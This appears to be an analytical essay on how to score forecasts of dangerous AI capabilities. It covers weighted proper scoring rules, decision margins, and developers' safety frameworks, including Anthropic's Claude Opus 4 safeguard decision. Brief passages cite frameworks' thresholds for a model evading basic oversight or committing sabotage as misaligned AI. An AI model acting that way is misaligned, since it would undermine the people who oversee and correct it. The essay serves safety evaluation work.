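Beta curves provide a simple way to move the weight. A Beta(α, β) weight is proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat and gives the same rankings as the Brier score. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, give a recipe for placing the peak at a best guess of the cutoff, here p*:

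α = (k − 2)p* + 1, β = (k − 2)(1 − p*) + 1.

The number k, which must be at least 3, expresses confidence in the guess, and a larger k makes the curve narrower. With p* = 0.05 and k = 22, the result is Beta(2, 20). The table applies several weights to the two errors from the earlier example. (Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each score has its own units.)

| Weight on cutoffs | Extra penalty for 4% when the truth is 8% | Extra penalty for 40% when the truth is 60% |
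|---|---|---|
| Brier: 2 everywhere | 0.0016 | 0.0400 |
| Log: 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.0163 | 0.0811 |
| Beta(2, 20) | 0.0062 | 0.00006 |
| All at 5%, with costs of 1 and 19 | 0.60 | 0 |

The 20-point error counts 25 times as much as the four-point error under the Brier score, and five times as much under the log score. Under Beta(2, 20), the four-point error instead counts about 110 times as much as the 20-point error. The Beta score remains strictly proper because its weight is positive at every cutoff between 0 and 1.

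Zhu and colleagues call this kind of score a weighted Brier score and propose it for medical risk models. In one of their examples, most patients would consider a missed case about seven times as bad as needless treatment, so the weight should peak at a risk of 1/8. Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) both peak there, but Beta(2, 8) is wider, which suits a doctor who is unsure of the ratio or a population whose members differ on it. A young cancer patient might reasonably accept surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%, so at a 15% risk the right treatment depends on the patient. An AI developer that uses one score for several capabilities has a similar reason to spread the weight, because missing a biological-weapons capability and missing a cyber capability need not be equally harmful.

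### What medicine learned about cutoffs

Medical statisticians have argued about these weights for two decades. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the decision curve, which plots a model's "net benefit" at each cutoff:

net benefit = share of patients treated correctly − (c/(1 − c)) × share treated needlessly.

At a cutoff of 5%, c/(1 − c) is 1/19, so 19 needless treatments cancel out one correct treatment. A doctor can compare the model's curve with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. At any cutoff, net benefit ranks models in the same order as the average of ℓ_c.

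Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers used net benefit in 2017 to argue against the Brier score, on the grounds that the score averages over cutoffs no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation with a million patients, 20% of whom had the disease. Some of the results are below, where higher net benefit and lower Brier scores are better.

| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score limited to cutoffs of 5–20% |
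|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and ranks treating no one above using the highly sensitive test. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, that ranking is badly wrong. Assel and colleagues concluded that net benefit is the better measure. Flores and colleagues concluded more narrowly that averaging over cutoffs is fine as long as the average includes only plausible ones.

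Their version of the Brier score replaces any forecast below a lower limit a with a, and any forecast above an upper limit b with b. It then computes the Brier score and subtracts the score a perfect forecast would get after the same clipping. The result is proportional to the average decision cost over cutoffs between a and b. With limits of 1% and 10%, forecasting 4% when the true probability is 8% adds 0.0016 to the expected score, but forecasting 40% when it is 60% adds nothing, since both become 10%. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because assessors whose true forecast is beyond a limit can report any other value beyond that limit without changing their score.

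Limiting the range of cutoffs can change which model a doctor should choose. Guidelines use different cutoffs (1.66%, 2% and 3%) for how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models on data from a US screening consortium. One of them, which they had trained with an internal cutoff of 2%, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only cutoffs between 1.66% and 3%, that model had the best score, about 18% lower than the rest.

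They prefer a range to a Beta curve because experts can reason about the two ends of a range. Below some cutoff, the harm of acting outweighs any realistic benefit, and above another, nobody would demand so much certainty before acting. A Beta curve also requires a number for its spread, which experts find hard to supply or justify. Its peak can mislead too, since Beta(2, 20) peaks at 5% but has 72% of its weight above 5%. If we measure cutoffs in log-odds, the peak moves to 9%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

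A very wide range has a similar problem. If a company believes that a missed crossing is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, weighting every cutoff in that range equally puts about 90% of the weight on ratios between 10 and 100. Equal weighting on the log-odds scale splits the weight evenly between ratios of 10 to 100 and ratios of 100 to 1,000. Flores and colleagues provide a bounded log score that uses this log-odds weighting, which seems the more natural choice for rare catastrophes.

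Knowing the range of plausible cutoffs also limits where forecasts need to be accurate. With one known cutoff, an assessor need only put each model on the correct side of it. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that uncertainty about the conditions of use calls for calibration across a band, but not across the whole scale. If a developer's plausible cutoffs lie between 1% and 10%, crossings should occur in about 3% of cases given a 3% forecast, but this decision doesn't depend on whether they occur in 70% of cases given a 70% forecast.

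### How machine learning chooses its weights

Few machine-learning researchers choose the weights deliberately. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and checked a few of the results by hand. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, appearing in 56% and 61% of the relevant papers. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as the Brier score. In the Schervish representation, accuracy puts all its weight at a cutoff of 0.5, which treats a missed crossing and a false alarm as equally bad.

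At the third conference, which covers health, 79% of the relevant papers used AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that AUC is also an average of the losses from wrong decisions across cutoffs, with weights that depend on the classifier's own distribution of scores. Comparing two classifiers by AUC therefore means treating a missed case as worse for one than for the other, even on the same task. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier.

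Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that no single curve could suit every problem, and recommend that researchers report one result with weights based on their own judgement and another with a standard curve. Hand's original standard, Beta(2, 2), treats the two errors symmetrically. Researchers with very rare positives, in one case only 0.032% of examples, found this unsuitable. The revised standard puts the curve's peak at the base rate, so it penalises a missed positive more when positives are rarer. That is a poor default for dangerous capabilities, because seeing no crossings so far tells a developer something about how often they happen but not how much harm one would do.

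The H-measure also evaluates each classifier at the cutoffs that work best for its scores. This is reasonable for a safety classifier whose operators will tune the cutoff anyway, but less appropriate for an assessor's stated probabilities. An assessor who always reports a tenth of the true probability still ranks models correctly, and so is not penalised. A company that compares those reports with a cutoff of 5% would miss crossings. The weighted Brier score penalises these underestimates.

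Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group's average forecast with how often the event happened. Schneider and colleagues prove that no weighting of decision costs can reproduce it. When decisions are independent, the harm from changing one forecast doesn't depend on the other forecasts, but the change in calibration error does, because an overestimate can cancel out an underestimate in the same group.

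### Adding a penalty to an ordinary score

A company that wants to emphasise its cutoff without ignoring the rest of the scale can add the cost of the wrong action to the Brier score:

(p − y)² + λ × ℓ_p*(p, y).

In the Schervish representation, this is a uniform weight of 2 with a spike of size λ at p*. If p* is 0.05 and λ exceeds 1.28, saying 4% when the true probability is 8% is a worse error than saying 40% when it is 60%.

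Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, studies a related score for choosing among several classes. It adds a fixed penalty whenever the class with the highest probability is wrong, so that every correct classification scores better than every incorrect one. The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't guarantee this. In an example with three classes, a forecast that gives 51% to the wrong class and 49% to the right one scores 0.52, while a correct but less confident forecast scores 0.65. Ahmadian calculates that a penalty just above 1/6 is enough to prevent this with three classes, a quarter of the penalty in earlier work. With two classes, such as "crossed" and "not crossed", the smallest sufficient penalty shrinks to zero.

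The proof that the score is strictly proper assumes a fixed rule for choosing one class when several tie. If every tied class counts as correct, an assessor can avoid the penalty by giving all classes the same probability. An assessor who believes the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% would expect a better score from doing this than from reporting those beliefs once the penalty exceeds about 0.09.

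A more serious limitation for safety decisions is that the penalty assumes the decision-maker picks the most probable class and that all wrong choices are equally bad. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 60% chance of being below OpenAI's High threshold, 30% of being High and 10% of being Critical. Ahmadian's score treats "below High" as the decision, but a company with a cutoff of 5% for Critical would apply the Critical safeguards. Ahmadian suggests that a full table of costs would probably work too, but doesn't prove it. The result in *ECUAS$_n$* supplies the missing proof, because the cost of taking the action that is best under a forecast is always a proper score, and adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score.

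Ahmadian's experiments, which used the penalty to choose between saved versions of image classifiers, do not show that it helps in practice. In the four ten-class settings where the choice made a difference, classification was slightly better with larger penalties, but the improvement was indistinguishable from noise in the main comparison. Average calibration error rose from 0.194 with no penalty to 0.248 with the largest.

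### When nobody knows the cost of a catastrophe

All these methods need at least a rough idea of how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do, but comparing two assessors may not require an exact figure.

Suppose assessors A and B each judge the same 100 models, and later studies find that 10 had reached T. A gives 30 models a 30% chance of having reached T, including nine that had, and gives the other 70 a 1% chance. B gives 60 models a 17% chance, including all ten that had reached T, and gives the other 40 a 0.1% chance. Both are well calibrated, and A has the better Brier score (0.073 compared with 0.083). The table shows the total cost of the company's mistakes if it followed each assessor, counting one false alarm as 1.

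| Cost of a missed crossing | Action cutoff | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 31 | 50 |
| 19 | 5.0% | 40 | 50 |
| 29 | 3.3% | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 71 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 90 | 50 |

With A, the company makes 21 false alarms and misses one crossing. With B, it makes 50 false alarms and misses none. The ranking changes when a missed crossing costs 29. If one faction in the company thinks the ratio is 50 and another thinks it is 500, they should both choose B, and the difference between their estimates doesn't matter. If their estimates are 10 and 50, it does. (At a ratio of 200, A's forecasts of 1% also trigger action, so the company acts on all 100 models. Above 999, the same happens with B, and the company no longer needs either assessor to make this decision.)

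When the plausible range includes 29, the company has to average over the range, and it matters which of the two costs is uncertain. Flores and colleagues hold the full harm of a missed case fixed and let the harm of treatment vary. This suits prostate cancer because patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. For dangerous capabilities, the opposite assumption fits better because the harm of a catastrophe is the more uncertain cost.

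In the example, this reverses the ranking. The ratios run from 10 to 90, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the harm of a catastrophe is fixed and the cost of acting varies, the average total is 1.77 for A and 1.92 for B, in units of that harm, so A is better. If the cost of a false alarm is fixed at 1 and the cost of a missed crossing varies, the averages are 57 for A and 50 for B, so B is better, because high ratios now come with higher stakes and count for more in the average. A developer that adopts a medical score unchanged would therefore give too little weight to the worst cases. To correct this, it should divide the cost ℓ_c at each cutoff by c before averaging.

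There is some evidence that rough weights are still useful. Schneider and colleagues tested scores whose weights came from plausible guesses about costs. The scores' rankings of models still agreed well with the decision costs after large changes to the guesses. The results were weaker in a more realistic test, in which a wind-farm operator decided whether to bid in an electricity market. The median agreement between their scores and the operator's profits was 0.16, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and the agreement was sometimes negative across repeated samples. The best conventional measure reached 0.09.

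Researchers can also learn the weights from past losses. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to weight a proper score for numerical forecasts so that the score stays proper and matches the losses from later decisions. Their method needs many examples of forecasts followed by measured losses. A retailer that forecasts demand can collect these every day, but no such record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI, so those weights have to come from judgement.

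## The case for scoring the whole range evenly

Both kinds of weight require a company to guess in advance which errors will matter. Counting every capability level equally, as the ordinary CRPS does, avoids that guess and gives assessors a reason to be honest about the whole scale.

If the company scores only the levels at or above its threshold, the score is proper but not strictly proper, and assessors have no incentive to report their true probabilities below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the company later lowers it to 50. Its records then show how well each assessor judged levels from 60 upwards, but not the levels between 50 and 60, where it now has to make decisions. A bell-shaped weight preserves some incentive at every level, but the incentive is tiny far from the threshold. With a threshold of 60 and a width of 5, the penalty for misreporting a probability at level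 40 is about one three-thousandth of the penalty for the same misreport at 60.

Thresholds change. Anthropic, for example, has revised its own for automated AI research. People also act at different thresholds, and a government might choose one that no company uses. Since the CRPS covers every possible threshold, it is a reasonable score to publish for readers whose thresholds are unknown.

However, whether a score is even depends on the scale. Allen and colleagues proved that weighting a scale is the same as stretching it, so a company that chooses a scale also chooses weights, even if it declines to set any explicitly. Suppose one assessor estimates that a model speeds up AI research 1.5 times when the true figure is 2, and another estimates 8 times when the true figure is 10. On the ordinary scale, the second error is four times as large (2 compared with 0.5). If we count doublings instead,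 the first error is larger (0.42 doublings compared with 0.32).

### How often each score picks the better forecaster

A more practical objection to weighting is that it may waste data. Three groups of statisticians have tested this with simulated forecasts. They all used the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average case-by-case difference between two forecasters' scores is bigger than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, if two forecasters are equally good, the test gives a false result in favor of each about 2.5% of the time.

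Lerch and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions of each simulation and found no consistent benefit from weighting. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied with simulations in which weighting helped, and Allen and colleagues later found that it also helped in 1,000 repetitions of a similar design. In the table, the region of interest is everything beyond a threshold, which the researchers varied.

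| Simulation | How the two forecasts differ | Observations per test | Even scores | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerch and colleagues, first design | One is correct, the other has the wrong shape throughout | Enough to expect 5 in the region | The log score does as well or better | No clear gain |
| Second design, thin-tailed truth | Both are too heavy above zero, one more so | 100 | Same at every threshold | The CRPS version picks the better forecast more often as the threshold rises |
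| Second design, heavy-tailed truth | Both are too thin above zero, one more so | 100 | Same at every threshold | Correct picks fall to zero as the threshold rises |
| Holzmann and Klar | One errs mainly below zero, the other mainly above | 100, or enough to expect 10 in the region | Each forecast preferred about 2.5% of the time | Usually prefer the forecast that is accurate in the region more often |
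| Allen and colleagues | One errs mainly below zero, the other mainly above | 100 | About 2.5% | Correct picks generally rise with the threshold, and wrong picks fall to almost none |

Lerch and colleagues explain their first result with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the forecasts gave to all the data. A test based on the even log score makes almost exactly this comparison, so ignoring the observations outside a region only discards evidence. The weighted scores seemed to improve as the region became more extreme because the sample grew. To expect five observations in the region, a researcher needs 100 cases if it contains 5% of outcomes and 500 if it contains 1%.

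In the heavy-tailed simulation, weighting did harm. Once the threshold was so high that none of the 100 observations exceeded it, the weighted scores favoured whichever forecast gave a lower probability of exceeding it. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the same effect caused the apparent gains in the thin-tailed simulation, where the forecast with the thinner tail happened to be the better one.

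The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose each model it assesses has a 5% chance of having reached T. Among 20 models, there is a 36% chance that none has. In that case, an assessor who always says 0% gets a better Brier score at T than one who correctly says 5%. Scoring the whole range evenly doesn't solve this problem if the assessors differ only about levels above T. It helps if they also differ about lower levels, where the developer has outcomes to check.

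Holzmann and Klar don't dispute the theorem, but they argue that people who weight scores have a different aim. If a company cares only about one region, a forecast that is accurate there and poor elsewhere is as useful to it as one that is accurate everywhere. In Lerch and colleagues' second design, both forecasts were correct below zero, so ignoring that half of the scale could not help. In Holzmann and Klar's design, the forecasts erred on opposite sides by equal amounts, so an evenly weighted score gives them the same expected grade, and more data would not separate them.

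Their example from finance shows both the benefit of weighting and how much data it can need. They compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily share returns over 1,525 days. The models did not differ significantly on the even log score, with a test statistic of −0.39 (values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level). On a log score weighted to days when the shares lost more than 1%, the second model did significantly better (2.38). On days with gains, the first did better, but the difference was just short of significant (−1.93). The threshold-weighted CRPS did not show a significant difference for the losses (1.38), even though about 450 days had losses that large.

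The weighted log score in that example is called the censored likelihood. It applies the usual log score to outcomes inside the region, and for outcomes outside, it scores only the total probability that the forecast put outside the region. Holzmann and Klar prove that a one-sided test between two forecasts in a region is more powerful with this score than with any other score that depends only on the forecast inside that region. So if a company has little data and wants to compare two assessors above T, it may do better with the censored likelihood than with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

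Weighting is therefore worthwhile when assessors are good at different parts of the scale, but wasteful when one of them is better throughout. When Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation over 106 quarters, weighting left the rankings much the same but generally made the differences less statistically significant. A developer has far less data than any of these studies, and with either kind of score probably couldn't tell which of two similar assessors is better.

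### When a single threshold hides the worst errors

Judging forecasts at one threshold can mislead even when data are plentiful. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, language models forecast quantities in simulated games of Freeciv, an empire-building strategy game, giving five percentiles for each, from the 10th to the 90th. Scoring the same forecasts across the whole range instead of at one threshold reversed the correlation between capability and performance, most sharply for four quantities that often collapse, such as a player's treasury and territory. Across 28 models, the correlation for these four was +0.50 on the Brier score, with the threshold at the median outcome of 55 simulated worlds, and −0.51 on the CRPS, which covers the whole range.

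The more capable models detected rapid growth and extended it further, so their highest percentiles were far too high when growth stopped. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still gave a median about seven million times the eventual figure. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, the correlation on the CRPS was −0.62. It was +0.61 when the growth was steady instead of exponential and a similar fall followed.

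Testing a few more thresholds would not have exposed the problem. The researchers tried nine, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes, on 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in US states. In forecasts 16 weeks ahead, more capable models did better at all nine thresholds (correlations of +0.28 to +0.55) but worse on the CRPS (−0.40).

This can happen even though the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, because much of the sum can come from levels that almost no outcome reaches. Suppose an outbreak ends with 500 cases. One forecaster had given a 30% chance of 2,000 cases, another had given a 10% chance of a million, and both otherwise expected fewer than 1,000. At a threshold of 1,000, the second forecaster has the better Brier score (0.01 compared with 0.09). But the levels above 1,000 add 0.3² × 1,000 = 90 to the first forecaster's CRPS and 0.1² × 999,000 = 9,990 to the second's.

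The study is a good reason not to rely on one threshold when the scale has no upper limit, as with a speed-up in AI research. It is weaker evidence for even weights on a scale that stops at 100, where no estimate can be wrong by more than 100 points. The higher percentiles were also partly justified. In the games, outcomes should have fallen below the models' 90th percentiles 90% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time on average, and the more capable models tended to be closer to 90%. The more capable models scored worse because their misses were so large. A company that would take the same action at any level above T might still prefer their forecasts.

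### What happens when models train on weighted scores

Weights have larger effects when people use a score to train a forecasting model, because training moves the model's errors to wherever the score penalises them least. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, using a simple statistical model that corrects two-day wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations. They trained one version on the ordinary CRPS and others on the CRPS restricted to levels above a threshold.

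With the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, weighted training improved the score above the threshold by about 1.3% on average, but worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.64% in one version of the model and 2.85% in another. The gains extended to nearby thresholds but became losses at lower ones. A company that tuned a forecasting model to one capability threshold and later lowered the threshold could therefore get worse forecasts than if it had trained evenly. Weighted training also needed a lot of data, and brought little benefit with 21 months of observations from a single station.

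The trade-off arises when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. A model that can represent the true distribution will learn it from any strictly proper score, given enough data. Results from the Netherlands fit this explanation. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) found a strong trade-off in linear models, but their best neural networks improved forecasts of extreme winds without significantly worsening the rest.

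A flexible model doesn't make even scoring safe, though. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times on the ordinary CRPS, changing only the training randomness. The 100 networks had almost identical scores, but some were reasonably well calibrated for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, while others were badly miscalibrated there. Anyone choosing among them by the even score couldn't have told which were which. This is a serious problem for even scoring, because a developer could likewise pick an assessment method with an excellent overall score but poor accuracy near T.

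### Mixing the two scores

The 2025 study's remedy is to train on a sum of the two scores:

CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS.

With a step weight at T, the mixed score gives every level below T a weight of 1 and every level above it 1 + γ. It is strictly proper because no level has zero weight. This also removes a difficulty in training, since several different models can tie for the best score when levels below T have zero weight.

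A little extra weight can help a lot. With γ = 5, the neural networks' average miscalibration above 12.5 metres per second fell by 49%, while their ordinary CRPS worsened by only 0.11%. In the 2024 experiments by Wessel and colleagues, γ = 20 kept nearly all of the improvement above the threshold and cut the overall loss from 3.64% to 1.58%.

The value of γ has no direct meaning because the two scores are usually of different sizes, so researchers choose it by trying several values. Hakvoort and colleagues tuned their weights by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with separate goals for ordinary and extreme winds. The best weights differed from model to model. This procedure shows how much accuracy is lost in one range when it improves in the other, but somebody still has to decide how much loss is acceptable. An AI developer also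 has too few assessed models to hold many back for testing.

On a capability scale from 0 to 100, a company can choose the mixture more directly. The weights add up to 1, with a share m in a bell curve around T and the rest spread evenly across the scale. The mixed score then equals the average Brier score at a threshold drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. If mistakes are equally harmful at every threshold, m should be the company's probability that its decisions will depend on a level close to the present T, and 1 − m its probability that they will depend on some other level it can't predict. A company that expects to rewrite its threshold soon should choose a small m.

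A company can check its choice of m, the share of weight near T, against particular errors. With T at 60 and a bell of width 5, the 25-point error far below T and the four-point error across T from the earlier example receive equal penalties when m is about 40%. A company that considers the four-point error worse should choose a higher m.

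## The case for a margin in the decision

All the weights so far change how a company grades its assessors. A company can instead grade them neutrally and make its rule for acting more cautious. Assessors then report their best estimate and how uncertain it is, and the company adds safeguards some way before the estimate reaches the threshold.

The main argument for this division of labour is that caution is easier to add to a neutral estimate than to remove once it is mixed in. Suppose an assessor measures a speed-up in AI research at 1.6 times but reports 1.9 to be on the safe side. If the company also acts early, it has counted the same worry twice. A regulator with a different threshold would mistake 1.9 for the measured value.

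The proper weighted scores described earlier don't encourage this kind of shading, so a company could use both a weighted score and a margin. The remaining disagreement is over whether weights add much once the company has a margin.

### How large the margin should be

Let θ be a model's true level and x the estimate. Assume the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the assessor considered every level equally likely before the test (a "flat prior"). After the test, the assessor's beliefs about θ are normally distributed around x, with the same standard deviation. The margin follows in three steps.

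1. The probability that the model has reached T is Φ((x − T)/σ), where Φ is again the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.
2. The company should act when this probability exceeds its action cutoff: Φ((x − T)/σ) > p*.
3. Let z(1 − p*) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − p*. Because the curve is symmetric, the condition becomes

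x > T − z(1 − p*)σ.

If the threshold is 2, the standard deviation is 0.3, and a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, then p* is 0.05, z is 1.645, and the margin is 0.49. The company should therefore act on any estimate above about 1.51. The table shows how often it would act on models at various true levels.

| True speed-up | Acts, if it waits for an estimate of 2 | Acts, with the margin |
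|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 49% |
| 1.7 | 16% | 74% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 95% |
| 2.2 | 75% | 99% |

Without a margin, the company misses a model exactly at the threshold half the time, because the error is as likely to be downward as upward. With the margin, it misses such a model 5% of the time. (That this equals p* is a result of the flat prior and the symmetric errors. In general, the chance that a model with a given estimate has crossed is not the same as the chance of missing a model that has.)

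The margin disappears if the two mistakes are equally bad, since p* is then 0.5 and z is zero. It also shrinks in proportion to σ. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the company could wait until 1.84, and with 0.6 it would have to act from 1.01. A company that finds the safeguards burdensome can therefore reduce the margin by measuring more precisely.

The choice of a flat prior strongly affects the cutoff. Suppose that before the test, the assessor expected a speed-up of about 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The assessor would then average the estimate with that expectation, and the company should act only on estimates above 2.10, which is higher than the threshold. If the assessor had expected 1.8, the cutoff would be 1.50. A flat prior prevents a company from using its own optimism about a model to dismiss a worrying result, but it also discards knowledge such as how the previous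 model performed.

### Buffers and early warnings in the frameworks

No developer's framework contains this formula, but the three largest developers have all used some form of margin. Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical capability levels, so that a model triggers an alert if a later one might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a critical level, and Google DeepMind (2024) promised in its first framework to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached one.

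Google's buffer mainly covers growth between assessments, whereas the formula above covers measurement error, and a company needs room for both. If the speed-up might grow by 0.2 before the next test, give or take 0.2, the two uncertainties combine to √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. The alert threshold should then be 2 − 0.2 − 1.645 × 0.36, or about 1.21. Google can test more often or change the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

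A buffer of this kind works only if capabilities don't jump past it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explicitly assumes that there will be no large jumps in capability when compute and research effort increase gradually, but it sets no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a buffer that used to last six months might last only a few weeks.

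Google's current framework, from April 2026, also has "tracked capability levels", which are below some of the critical ones and have lighter requirements. One covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches this level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control, so the caution is built into the definition of the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon separately against both kinds of level. Google also applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of its normal development (Google DeepMind, 2025).

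OpenAI's indicative thresholds can also contain a margin, because the company can set the test score that prompts a review below the score it would expect from a dangerous model. A developer can create a similar margin by testing for an easier skill than the one it is worried about. Under version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025 and is no longer in force, Anthropic tested whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model failed, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the much greater ability needed to automate its researchers' work.

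The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and a threshold. In terms of the formula, the company chose this margin without knowing σ. It later disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and dropped the figure in October 2024.

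The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, replaced the number with a burden of proof. Under the rule in version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold, with headroom in case customers fine-tuned the model or thieves stole and improved it. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk. Under another footnote, it could limit further training of a model just below a threshold.

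The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It has no general rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold until the company shows otherwise. The remaining caution is in the wording of particular thresholds. The one for sabotage by misaligned AI applies once it is "plausible" that a model could do irreversible damage, and one clause of the threshold for automated research applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress.

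Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would set p* at zero. With normally distributed errors, the probability of a crossing is never exactly zero, however low the estimate, so the company would have to treat every model as dangerous. In practice, assessors who use the phrase must have in mind some small probability at which they would consider a risk ruled out. None of the three companies gives a number for it.

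### One set of costs, two jobs

The margin depends on the same costs as the cost-weighted scores, because both start from the action cutoff, p*. The margin is for choosing an action now, based on a probability that may be wrong, and the scores are for grading that probability later, when someone finds out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

A margin in the decision and an honest scoring rule can't replace each other. Suppose two assessors both estimate a speed-up of 1.6, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with 0.1. The first reports a 9% chance that the model has reached 2, and the second about a 0.003% chance. The company should act on the first report and wait on the second, but it can't use the decision rule to determine which assessor to believe. If the second is overconfident and the errors are really as large as 0.3, the company will act only on estimates of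 at least 1.84 and will miss a model exactly at the threshold 29% of the time instead of 5%. An honest scoring rule, applied to enough past estimates, would expose the overconfidence.

This is an argument for scoring the whole range evenly. Few models are ever near a threshold, but a company can check its estimates for many weaker ones, learn how large its errors are, and use that to set the margin for models near the threshold. A company that graded only its judgements near T would learn σ much more slowly.

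However, the argument assumes that errors are about the same size everywhere. Tests often become less informative near the top of their range, so a suite that measures weak models to within 0.1 might measure a strong one only to within 0.5. A margin based on the average error would then be far too small for the strong model. This seems to be the best remaining reason to give levels near T some extra weight even if the company has a margin, since setting the margin correctly requires an accurate estimate of σ near T.

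A margin also changes which estimates need the most care. In the example, the company adds safeguards whether the assessor reports 1.98 or 2.02, but the difference between 1.49 and 1.53 decides whether the model gets them. An auditor who reviewed only estimates close to 2 would miss the ones where a small error changes the decision.

### Claude Opus 4

The clearest example of acting on a margin is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company applied its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft, without having concluded that the model needed them. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

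Part of the evidence was a controlled trial, described in Anthropic's system card for the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

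Anthropic compared these figures with two benchmarks. It judged that an uplift of 5 times or more would indicate significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It derived both from a simple model with assumptions about how many people might attempt an attack, how often such attacks happen now, and how much of the difficulty lies in acquisition, and it warned that the results were sensitive to those assumptions.

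Opus 4 was therefore below even the lower benchmark, and a company that compared only best estimates with thresholds would have released it under the old safeguards. But 2.53 is close to 2.8, and the uncertainty is large. The chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 can be roughly calculated on a logarithmic scale with a flat prior, but the result depends on what the ± means. It could be the spread among participants, which would make the averages more precise than they look (the table assumes ten people in each group), or it could already be the standard error of each average.

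| Model | Measured uplift | Chance of more than 2.8, if ± is the spread | Chance of more than 2.8, if ± is the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 28% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.3% | 20% |

With an action cutoff of 5%, Opus 4 needed the safeguards on either reading. Sonnet 4 needed them only on the second. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its older standard, which a 5% cutoff would justify if the averages were fairly precise but not if they were as imprecise as in the last column. (The choice of benchmark matters just as much. The chance that Opus 4's true uplift was above 5 is about 11% on the second reading and almost nil on the first.)

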